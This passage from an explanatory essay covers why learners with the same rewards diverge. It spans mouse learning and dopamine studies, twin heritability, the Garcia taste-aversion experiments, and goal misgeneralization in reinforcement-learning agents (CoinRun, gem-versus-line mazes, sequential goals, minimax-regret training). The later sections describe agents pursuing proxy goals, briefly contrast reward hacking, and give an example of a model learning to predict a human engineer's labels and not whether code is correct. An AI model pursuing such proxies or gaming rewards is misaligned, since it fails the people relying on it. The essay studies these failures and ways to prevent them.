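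Trainers usually start animals on an easy version of a task, but these mice got the full version from the first day, and it never changed. Thirty of the 40 mice reached at least 70% correct, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The other ten had not learned the task after more than 4,300 trials.

At first the mice ignored the pattern. Many came to favour one direction, and this bias usually grew over the first few days while their accuracy stayed at chance. Later they began to use the pattern, but in different ways. Some learned to respond to it on either side, while others learned to respond to it on only one side. For example, a mouse might turn right when it saw the pattern on the right and turn left otherwise. This works about as well, because a pattern that isn't on the right must be on the left. Most mice were somewhere between these extremes.

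The researchers told the strategies apart by comparing how often a mouse turned right in each kind of trial. Suppose a mouse turns right on 90% of trials with the right pattern, 20% of trials with the left pattern and 20% of blank trials. Its "right slope" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so it turns right much more often when it sees the right pattern than when it sees no pattern. Its "left slope" is 0, so seeing the left pattern doesn't change how often it turns right. Its bias is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it tends to turn left when there is no pattern.

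A mouse's bias on days 4 to 8 strongly predicted both its slopes and its bias in the last five days of training, which could be weeks later. Mice that began by favouring the right learned more about the right pattern, and the most one-sided of them ended up favouring the left on blank trials. Two expert mice could therefore be equally accurate and still favour opposite sides when the screen was blank.

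The early bias seems to have come partly from luck and partly from a preference the mouse already had, such as using one paw more than the other. Blank trials were rewarded at random and the patterns came in random order, so one direction could happen to earn more reward for a while. In the two-option example, by contrast, the divergence comes from chance alone. The mice's pupils and licking showed no sign that they had noticed one side of the screen more than the other in the first days.

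The researchers also measured dopamine in the outer upper part of the striatum in 20 of the mice. During training, the dopamine response shifted from the water to the pattern, as it did from the juice to the light in the monkey experiments, but only for patterns the mouse used. In a mouse that relied on the right pattern, the left pattern produced little dopamine and the water after it still produced a lot, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate with both. The same water reward therefore produced different learning signals in different mice.

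Two further experiments tested what the dopamine does. In five mice, Liebana and colleagues used laser pulses to suppress its release in this region at random moments throughout training. These mice stayed at about 50% correct, although they still developed a bias and got quicker. In a second group (five mice in the paper's results, seven in its methods), the researchers trained the mice until they had one-sided strategies and then triggered dopamine release after wrong turns. The mice became less accurate with the pattern they relied on, and their other choices hardly changed. When the researchers gave them water after wrong turns instead, their choices changed on every kind of trial, and most on trials without their preferred pattern. The groups were small, but the contrast suggests that dopamine in this region teaches a mouse only about the pattern it already uses, while water teaches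 it more than that.

### How early habits steer later learning

To explain these results, the researchers built simple neural networks that learned the same task. Each network had three inputs: the left pattern, the right pattern, and a constant input for everything that stays the same from trial to trial. It output one value for turning left and another for turning right. In a shallow network, each input connects directly to the values. In a deep network, the signal passes through a middle layer, so an input's effect on a value is the product of two connection strengths, w₁ × w₂.

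In simplified form, the deep network learns like this:

change in w₁ = α × error × w₂

change in w₂ = α × error × w₁

Each connection changes in proportion to the strength of the other. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and the error is 1. If both connections have a strength of 0.1, each grows by 0.01 and their product rises by 0.0021. If both have a strength of 0.5, each grows by 0.05 and the product rises by 0.0525, which is 25 times as much. A shallow network has only one connection, which grows by 0.1 whether its strength is 0.1 or 0.5.

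A deep network therefore learns fastest about whatever it has already begun to use. If it starts out favouring right turns, it collects most of its rewards on trials with the right pattern, so it learns about that pattern first. The pattern and the general preference for turning right then together predict more reward than the network receives. The resulting prediction errors weaken the general preference, and the network begins to turn left when the right pattern is missing.

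Liebana and colleagues worked out where this process slows down by looking for fixed points, which are settings of the connections at which the average change is zero. A network with an early preference for the right passes close to several of them in turn.

| Fixed point | What the network has learned | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Turns either way |
| 1 | Turning right pays | Turns right whatever is on the screen |
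| 2 | The right pattern makes turning right pay better | Still mostly turns right |
| 3 | Turn right for the right pattern, otherwise left | Gets most trials right using one pattern |
| 4 | Each pattern calls for its own turn | Gets most trials right using both patterns |

Networks that start out favouring the left go through the mirror image of these stages, and more balanced ones go almost straight from the first stage to the last. All the points except the last are saddle points, which resemble the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but there is still a way down. Learning becomes very slow near a saddle point and then speeds up again. Simulated learners that never mastered the task had stayed close to point 1 or 2, and the same may have happened to the ten mice that failed.

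The deep network reproduced the range of strategies, the link between early bias and later strategy, and the long period at chance. The shallow network has no equivalent of point 3, and its simulated learners all started improving immediately and became balanced. The deep network also needed separate error signals for separate pathways to reproduce the difference between extra dopamine and extra water.

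This is good evidence that the simplest kind of reinforcement learning cannot explain how these mice learned, but it is weaker evidence for the particular network. A version with every input connected to every middle unit did not fit the data, and some larger versions produced only balanced learners, so the result depends on details of the wiring that nobody has confirmed in mice. However, a larger network that learned from the pixels of the patterns did reproduce the variety. The researchers accept that other learning rules might explain some of the results.

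In the model, point 4 is the only place where learning stops for good. A learner with a one-sided strategy is taking a longer route and should reach the same solution as the others with enough practice. Many of the mice never reached the level of skill that is usual in such experiments, so they may still have been on the way there. Even if they were, predicting a mouse's choices during those weeks would have required knowing how it behaved in its first few days as well as its rewards.

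### Identical mice in one home

In a 2013 study, researchers housed forty young female mice from a single inbred strain together in a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Twenty antennas recorded the mice's movements for three months. According to *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the study, the researchers measured each mouse's "roaming entropy". This is low for a mouse that keeps to a few places and high for one that spreads its time evenly over the whole enclosure.

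The mice became less alike, with the variance of their roaming scores growing 22-fold between the first of four periods and the last. Some growth was to be expected because the scores were running totals. If each mouse had differed from the average by the same amount in every period, its total would have ended four times as far from the average as after the first period, and the variance would have grown 16-fold. But the mice's first-period scores did not reliably predict how fast their totals rose afterwards, so new differences must have appeared later.

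Mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation (r = 0.46). Roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the number of new neurons. The number of times a mouse passed an antenna did not significantly predict the number of new neurons, and an estimate of the distance it travelled accounted for only 12% of the variation.

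Later experiments found similar divergence. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in a rich enclosure with 40 in ordinary cages. The mice in the enclosure differed more from one another in how they explored objects and in how many new neurons they had, but not in body weight, blood chemistry or how far they walked. This makes it less likely that the enclosure simply made everything about the mice more variable. However, the number of new neurons was not significantly related to any behaviour the researchers tested.

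Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues (2023), in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, tracked 38 mice for twelve weeks and compared 15 that kept roaming with 15 whose roaming declined, leaving out the other eight to sharpen the contrast. The sizes of different brain regions were much more strongly correlated across the steady roamers than across the mice whose roaming declined. Despite the paper's title, the researchers leave open whether behaviour shaped the brains or the brains differed from the start.

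### What made them different?

The explanation from the two-option example may well account for part of these results. One mouse happens to find something good in a far corner and becomes an explorer, while another finds nothing there and stays at home. But "identical" mice also differ in many ways before they enter the enclosure. Science in the Classroom includes the researchers' own list of possible causes. Even an inbred strain has a few genetic differences, genes switch on and off partly by chance, and the mice had occupied different positions in the womb and had different mothers. Their mothers' care may matter a good deal. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that ordinary differences in mothering go with differences in behaviour and new neurons among genetically uniform pups.

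The mice also lived together. Alongside the 2013 study, the same team kept a second group of 40 in an identical enclosure and watched some of them closely. Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues (2015) report in *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice* that, in the middle block of observations, mice that roamed more widely sniffed and approached others less (r = −0.49). The correlation leaned positive in the first block and was close to zero in the last. The researchers saw no bites or fights in the blocks they describe in detail, but a mouse can give way to another without a fight. Roaming was therefore related to social behavior, but these data don't show how.

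Torquet, Marti and colleagues (2018) addressed the social question more directly in *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*. They kept groups of 10 to 20 inbred male mice in "Souris City", a large enclosure in Paris where the only drink was at the end of a small maze. A mouse entered the maze alone and turned left or right. One side had sugar water and the other plain water, and the researchers swapped them every three or four days.

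Most mice followed the sugar to some extent, but 19 of the 86 kept going to the same side wherever the sugar was. Like the learners that settled on option A, they got a drink every time and rarely found out that the other side was better. They visited the maze less often than other mice and spent more time in the nest and near the food. Their dopamine neurons fired more than those of mice that switched often.

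These habits changed when the researchers regrouped the mice, which counts against the idea that they came from the mice's own past choices. The researchers took two groups and put the mice that switched least from both in one enclosure and the mice that switched most in the other. After three weeks, each new group again contained mice that switched a lot and mice that hardly switched, and a mouse's earlier habit did not predict its new one. Mice that had moved to the other enclosure now switched less, and those that had stayed switched more. The dopamine neurons of the mice that had moved also fired more.

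This is strong evidence that the mice were not locked into their behavior. A mouse's behavior alone in the maze depended partly on its current position among the others and changed within weeks when that position changed. But the mice that moved had to get used to an unfamiliar enclosure as well as unfamiliar companions, and the experiment used only 29 mice. The experiment also doesn't prove that learning was unimportant, because a mouse may have learned something from its new companions.

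### Choice, chance and rank

The most ambitious of these experiments was designed to show that mice become different through their own choices. In *Beyond nature, nurture, and chance*, Barde, Renner and colleagues (2025) put 16 genetically identical mice in a cage with a drinking station in each corner and kept another 16 in ordinary cages. Food and plain water were always available. To get sweetened water, a mouse had to poke its nose into a hole in the correct corner during a few hours of the night. The rule for which corner was correct changed ten times over about two months. In one task the correct corner stayed the same, in another it moved round the cage, and in others the mice had to alternate between opposite corners.

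The mice's success rates spread out over the two months, and mice that did well in one task usually did well in the next. During some tasks, though, the mice became more alike, then spread out again when the rule changed. So the same mice could diverge or converge, depending on how many ways a task allowed them to behave.

Barde and colleagues used simulations to test whether chance alone could explain the divergence. In one model, success made later success more likely. In two others, success changed only through random noise. They ran each model 1,000 times. The differences between simulated mice grew faster in the model with feedback, which counts against the two simplest accounts based on chance. But the researchers had estimated the strength of the feedback from the same mice, and the simulation cannot show why some mice started ahead. If a mouse began with slightly better eyesight or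 a higher rank, the same feedback would have enlarged that advantage too.

The senior researcher, Gerd Kempermann, goes further than the paper when he says in TU Dresden's *Beyond Nature, Nurture, and Chance* (2025) that, since the mice had the same genes and housing, "it was only their own choices" that affected their new neurons and connections. The experiment does not support "only", because sixteen mice shared four corners and a low-ranking mouse may have had fewer chances to try them. The finding about connections also rests on two of the best learners, two of the worst and two mice from ordinary cages. A correlation between learning and new neurons does not show which affected the other. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* still treats whether new neurons help to cause individuality as a key open question.

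Faure and colleagues point out that the competing explanations are compatible, because they may work at different speeds. Chance events in the womb could produce lifelong differences, experience could add to them over months, and a change of companions could alter behaviour within days or weeks. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting one mouse's choices decide what happens to a second mouse, so that both have the same experiences but only one chooses, but none of these studies did this.

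### Twins and adopted children

The mouse experiments suggest that learners with nearly the same reward function often end up behaving differently. Studies of human families seem to conflict with this. If early experience makes people diverge, the home they grow up in should have a large effect on their adult personality, but it apparently does not.

The main evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, and if the effects of genes simply add up, then

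similarity of identical twins = h² + c²

similarity of fraternal twins = ½h² + c²

Here h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, and c² is the share associated with growing up in the same family. If identical twins correlate at 0.46 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.23, then h² is 2 × (0.46 − 0.23) = 0.46 and c² is 0. Correlations of about this size are common for adult personality. Adoption studies also give a c² near 0, since unrelated children who grow up in the same family are hardly more alike in adult personality than strangers are.

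*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) is the largest summary of twin research. It covers 17,804 traits, from height to mental illness, and more than 14 million twin pairs, many of whom appear in several studies. The average heritability was 49%. For 69% of the traits, the data fitted a model in which twins resemble each other only because of their genes. In a smaller 2015 meta-analysis of personality alone, Vukasović and Bratko estimated heritability at 40%.

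These numbers are uncertain. Vukasović and Bratko got 47% from twin studies but only 22% from studies of families and adopted children. One possible reason is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make the twin estimates too high. Another is that some genes have effects only in combination, and identical twins are the only relatives who share every combination. Studies that measure common DNA variants directly give even lower estimates for personality, usually under 20%, although they miss the effects of rare variants. The conclusion about upbringing is more certain because twin and adoption studies both support it, using different methods.

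Identical twins who grow up together also remain different. A correlation of 0.46 between them leaves more than half of the variation unexplained by genes or family. Researchers call this remainder the "non-shared environment", but it also includes chance events in development and errors in the questionnaires. Identical twins presumably start life with very similar reward circuits, so the sort of divergence seen in the mice could account for much of the remainder.

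### Can people find their way back?

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's reward circuits appeared earlier, believes both that personality is fairly heritable and that people learn their values from experience. Someone once objected that these beliefs are contradictory. The objection assumes that parents control the rewards a child receives and that what children learn stays with them for life. Byrnes thinks both assumptions are mostly wrong.

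Parents can praise a child perhaps a few times a day. They can't see what the child is thinking, so they sometimes praise a child who has misbehaved without getting caught, and the child may not enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiant thoughts satisfying is rewarded as soon as each one occurs, which might be thousands of times a day, though that number is a guess. So even at home, children learn what their own reward function favours when they are with their parents, which may be very different from what the parents want.

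Children then leave home and keep learning. They move, change jobs, make friends and fall in love, and each change leads them to try other ways of thinking and behaving. Byrnes compares this to shaking a jar until its contents settle. In the two-option example, these changes correspond to the random tries, and people eventually discover the options that suit them, even if they had bad luck with those options as children. Since genes make people's reward functions differ somewhat, people with similar genes should end up somewhat alike, whichever home they started from.

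Several facts fit this account. The effects of parenting style tend to fade as children grow up, people can behave very differently with their friends and with their parents, and whole populations sometimes change their habits within a few years, as they did with mobile phones. Byrnes accepts that there are exceptions, since childhood accents usually last, and so do some phobias, perhaps because a frightened person avoids the experiences that would correct the fear.

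The fading of parental influence is not decisive evidence, however, because other explanations predict it too. Some genes may affect behaviour only in adulthood. Genes can also affect behaviour by changing a person's circumstances without changing the reward function. One reader of Byrnes's argument gave the example of someone whose genes make them small and weak. Aggressive people and rough sports are more dangerous for this person, who may therefore learn to be more anxious than a stronger person with the same innate rewards.

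Another reader objected that the range of possible lives is so large that someone who starts in one part of it may not have time to reach another. Upbringing also affects which parts people explore, through their language and their idea of who they are. There may be few true dead ends, because some series of steps usually leads to a better life if one is possible. This resembles the saddle points in the mouse experiment, where nothing blocks the way to the best strategy but some mice spend weeks without finding it.

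Both sides seem to be right about different kinds of behaviour. Continued learning works best for things that people try repeatedly in ordinary life, such as company, risk and hard work, which are mainly what personality questionnaires cover. It does little for options that people never try, including those they avoid on purpose, as many people avoid heroin, and those they don't have, such as a profession that does not exist where they live.

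### What heritability measures

Even a perfectly measured heritability would not reveal what behaviour a reward function produces, because it is a statement about differences:

heritability = variation due to genes ÷ total variation

Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents and surgery, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. In the same way, if everyone had the same innate liking for sweetness, it could strongly affect what people eat but would contribute nothing to the heritability of diet.

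Heritability also depends on the environments in which researchers measure it. Suppose that half of the agents from earlier, which could live on berries or leave for a job, inherit a discount factor of 0.9 and half inherit 0.7. In a world with only the bush, they all stay there, so there are no differences in behavior to attribute to genes. If the job with five unpaid steps appears, the patient agents leave and the impatient ones stay, and the heritability of working is 100%. If the job pays from the first step, everyone leaves and the differences disappear again. The genes and the reward function are the same in all three worlds, but a researcher who measured heritability in one of them could not predict from it what the agents would do in the others.

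Human studies also cover only part of the possible range of environments. Most of the twins grew up in fairly rich countries, and adoption agencies choose families carefully. Researchers who looked at worse conditions found lasting effects. In a study of children British families adopted from Romanian orphanages around 1990, those who had spent more than six months in an orphanage still had more social and attention problems as young adults than those who had left sooner. Byrnes excludes abuse and neglect from his claim for this reason.

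Culture can also narrow or widen the range. In *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability* (2022), Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue that when a useful practice spreads to everyone in a society, people's environments become more alike, and a larger share of the remaining differences is genetic. Heritability can therefore rise without genes having any more influence on behaviour. Heritability estimates from a single society also leave out most of the cultural differences between societies.

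The average behaviour of a population can change a great deal while its genes stay almost the same. In Gallup's polls, 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, and about 70% did by the early 2020s. That was too fast for genetic change or for the deaths of older people to explain all of it, so many people must have changed their minds as adults. Byrnes uses this shift as evidence that people keep learning. It is equally good evidence that the same innate rewards can support opposite opinions, depending on what people hear from friends, family and television.

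## Which features of a rewarded situation an agent learns to pursue

Two learners could have the same reward function and the same experiences in the same order, and still learn different things. A reward is a single number, but the event that brings it has many features. Suppose a child gets a sweet whenever an uncle visits, and the uncle always comes on a Sunday in a red jumper. The child could learn to look forward to the uncle, to Sundays or to red jumpers. Each predicts the sweets equally well, so what the child learns depends on which features it notices and links to sweets most readily. The difference will show only when the features stop occurring together, for example when the uncle visits on a Wednesday in a blue jumper.

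Credit assignment means working out which earlier events, and which features of them, led to an outcome. Every learner has built-in biases about what to credit, and psychologists found an example in rats.

### Sick rats and shocked rats

In the 1950s John Garcia was studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. As Domjan recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (2015), the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia and his colleagues suspected that water from the plastic bottles tasted slightly different. When they flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats' drinking dropped sharply.

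In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided mainly the taste, while the shocked rats avoided mainly the light and noise.

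The shocked rats and the sick rats avoided different cues, which rules out two simple explanations. If tastes were easier to learn about, both groups would have avoided the taste. If illness were a stronger punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Again, the shocked rats learned to avoid the size and the sick rats learned to avoid the taste.

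The critics' objection was reasonable, because neither experiment had a control group. A rat that has just been shocked may fear any new light, and a sick rat may avoid any new taste, without having learned that the light leads to shock or the taste to sickness. In 1981 Miller and Domjan showed that both effects exist but are brief. The fear of lights and noises was gone five minutes after a shock, and the wariness of tastes was gone six hours after the injection.

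In a better follow-up experiment, each rat experienced either a light or saccharin once, followed by either shock or illness. The next day it got the other punishment, so all these rats had been through both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. Rats with the other two combinations showed no sign of having learned anything.

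An adult rat might have learned to link illness with taste from experience, since stomach trouble usually follows eating. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the experiment used the feel of cardboard instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid a taste but not cardboard, while shock made them avoid cardboard but not a taste. This is good evidence that the tendency is largely innate, although Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen studies have tested all four combinations of cue and outcome.

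Experience also affects what an animal blames for an illness. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and made them ill with lithium half an hour later. Two days afterwards, mice that had been new to the drink avoided it, but those that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

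Part of the reason seems to lie in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain. About 34% of the neurons the researchers recorded in its central part responded to a new flavour, compared with 17% for a familiar one. These neurons became much less active once the mouse stopped drinking. Half an hour later, signals of illness from the hindbrain reactivated mainly the neurons that had responded to the new flavour. In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found that acetylcholine, a signalling chemical released during both the drink and the illness, helps to link the two.

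Two mice with the same innate dislike of nausea can have the same drink, get equally ill, and learn different things, for example if the drink is new to only one of them. Mice more readily associate illness with a new food than with a familiar one or a noise. This tendency is useful in the wild, where a new food is the more likely cause, but it belongs to the learning system and is not part of the rule that makes nausea bad.

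### The coin at the end of the level

Artificial agents also have biases toward certain features, which come from the network's architecture, the format of its inputs and the learning algorithm. Designers seldom choose these biases deliberately.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first well-known case. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent earned a reward of 10 only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

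Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, an agent remains competent but gets little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. Here the agent scored badly on a correct reward function, whereas in reward hacking an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

The agent still picked up many coins, because they were often in its way. The follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The small gap suggests that the standard agent had hardly learned to pursue coins, even though it got them in more than half of the levels.

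It is also hard to name what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. The agent's actor chose its moves, and its critic estimated the return to expect. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had matched the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Someone relying on the critic's values would have predicted the wrong behaviour. This is a problem for the idea in an earlier section that an agent's preferences are in its critic.

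Another of their agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

A little variation in the training levels can greatly change what an agent learns to pursue. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. That agent learned to find coins anywhere, even where it had never seen one.

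### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to pursue the original line's colour more than its shape.

To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line using either. An agent that relied on the green grid would easily detect a yellow gem but not a red line. It might therefore choose the gem without having any general preference for colour over shape.

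The results mostly fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. When choosing between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. Their training differed only in the random seed, a number that set the network's initial connections and the mazes it trained on. However, the grid an agent relied on did not explain everything, since an agent's choice between red and green lines explained only about 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred yellow gems to red lines.

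Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating the maze skilfully. It had the same reward function and training procedure as the other agents, and no test on white lines would have revealed the difference.

### One goal after another

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this for agents that learn one goal and then sometimes a second. They hope eventually to understand language models, which also go through several stages of training.

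The agents moved around eight-by-eight mazes, which they saw as images. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and the episode stopped after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. The goal was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible objects.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a different object, for three million steps. They then copied each agent and trained every copy for another three million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. For some later analyses, they also trained agents in mazes with a second object that did not affect the reward, which brought the total to 298.

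In the test, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond), so there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

An agent could easily have behaved erratically in this test, since its reward in training had never depended on a choice between most of these objects. To find out whether the choices made sense together, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, in the way that chess federations rate players:

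chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent usually picks A over B and B over C, the scores imply that it will pick A over C even more reliably. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of the predictions were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training.

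On average, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

This result seems to conflict with the one in which an agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, but the two experiments used different networks, images and objects. The colour preference also seems to have depended a good deal on which grid an agent used. Neither a preference for shape nor one for colour is likely to hold in every kind of agent.

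Agents trained in two stages also kept, on average, strong preferences for the features of their first goal. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. After the second stage, it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it a reward for three million steps. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects.

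When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new one gained less. An agent trained to reach a red diamond and then a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This resembles blocking, in which a rat learns nothing about a sound if a light already predicts the food. When the goals shared a feature, agents also often valued crosses much less if the cross was the second goal than if it was the first. The order of training had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

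### A formula for preferences

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It then simulates how training would change those numbers. The value of an object is

value = φ · S w

- φ is a list of the object's features, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for each one it lacks.
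- w is the list of ten weights, which change during training.
- S, the saliency matrix, sets how readily the agent learns to value each feature. It also allows for confusion between features, where training on one raises or lowers the value of another.

In each simulated step, the weights change so as to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term keeps this from going on for ever, and the process settles when the goal's value reaches a target of 1/τ, where τ is another setting of the model. If there is only one object in the maze and training continues until it settles, the result is

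new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S × old w) ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the target and the goal's current value. The rest of the formula divides the correction among the goal's features according to their saliency. Many different sets of weights would give the goal its target value, and training moves the weights to the nearest such set, an operation called projection.

For example, suppose that shape has a saliency of 2 and colour a saliency of 1, that there is no confusion between features, that all the weights start at 0, and that the target value is 4. If the goal is a red cross, Sᵀφ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, and the sum of their squares is 5. The new weights are therefore 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for red and 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 for cross. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives values of 0.8 for red and 3.2 for cross.

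A black cross is then worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8. Given a choice between them, the agent picks the cross with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.4), or about 92% of the time. The agent learns about shape twice as readily as about colour, but shape adds four times as much value because saliency multiplies both the change in a feature's weight and that weight's contribution to the value.

The same formula describes what happens when the agent trains on a second goal. Suppose that goal is a red ring, which starts with a value of 0.8 because it is red. The gap is 3.2, of which one fifth goes to red and four fifths to ring.

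| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.44 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.44 | 2.56 | 3.2 |

After training on a red cross and then a red ring, the agent chooses a black cross over a black ring about 65% of the time, even though it trained on the ring most recently. Reversing the training order reverses the preference. If the second goal is a black ring instead, it shares no features with the red cross and starts from 0, so the ring gets the full 3.2 and the order makes no difference.

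Squared saliency determines how much credit a feature gets. Fitting the model to the agents' choices gives values of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The higher value for red than for diamonds agrees with the behavior of the agent that trained on a red diamond and learned to pursue red more than the diamond shape.

### How well the formula predicts

The model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler models that ignore part of an agent's training. The table gives each model's average error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions). The middle column gives the error for agents whose training histories they left out when fitting the model. For the last column, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two.

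| Model | Left-out training histories | Two stages predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Ignores all but the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier training clearly matters, since a model that leaves it out does much worse. But a model that includes both goals without their order does almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents, and that their formula may not capture the effects of order properly.

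When the agent clearly preferred one of the two objects, the full model correctly predicted which one about 88% of the time. This fell to 79% when the researchers measured preference using only the attempts in which the agent reached an object. That is much better than guessing, but the model would still be wrong about roughly one in five clear preferences.

All the agents were trained in mazes, with the same network design and learning algorithm. The saliencies would presumably differ under other conditions, and the model does not derive them from the network's design. Researchers would have to estimate them by training similar agents and observing how they behave in unfamiliar situations. The model also adds up the values of separate features, so it could not describe an agent that pursued red crosses and black rings but avoided red rings and black crosses.

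Another limit is that Brown and Young trained only one agent, with one random seed, on each training history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, and that is reasonable for their averages. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could change what an agent preferred, so a single case, such as the agent that still liked blue diamonds, might have turned out differently with another seed.

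### Choosing what to train on

More accurate rewards would not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what label a human engineer would give it. Both policies make perfect predictions until the agent is given code that fools the engineer.

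One remedy is to train on situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, but designers may not know what those situations are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find them automatically. Regret is the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent for training, while the reward function stays the same. If an agent ignores the cheese in a maze and always runs to the corner, the adversary should find high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere and give the agent more of them.

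The adversary selects levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Low scores alone are a poor guide because an agent can score badly in an unsolvable level. Such a level has no regret, and training on it would teach the agent nothing about cheese.

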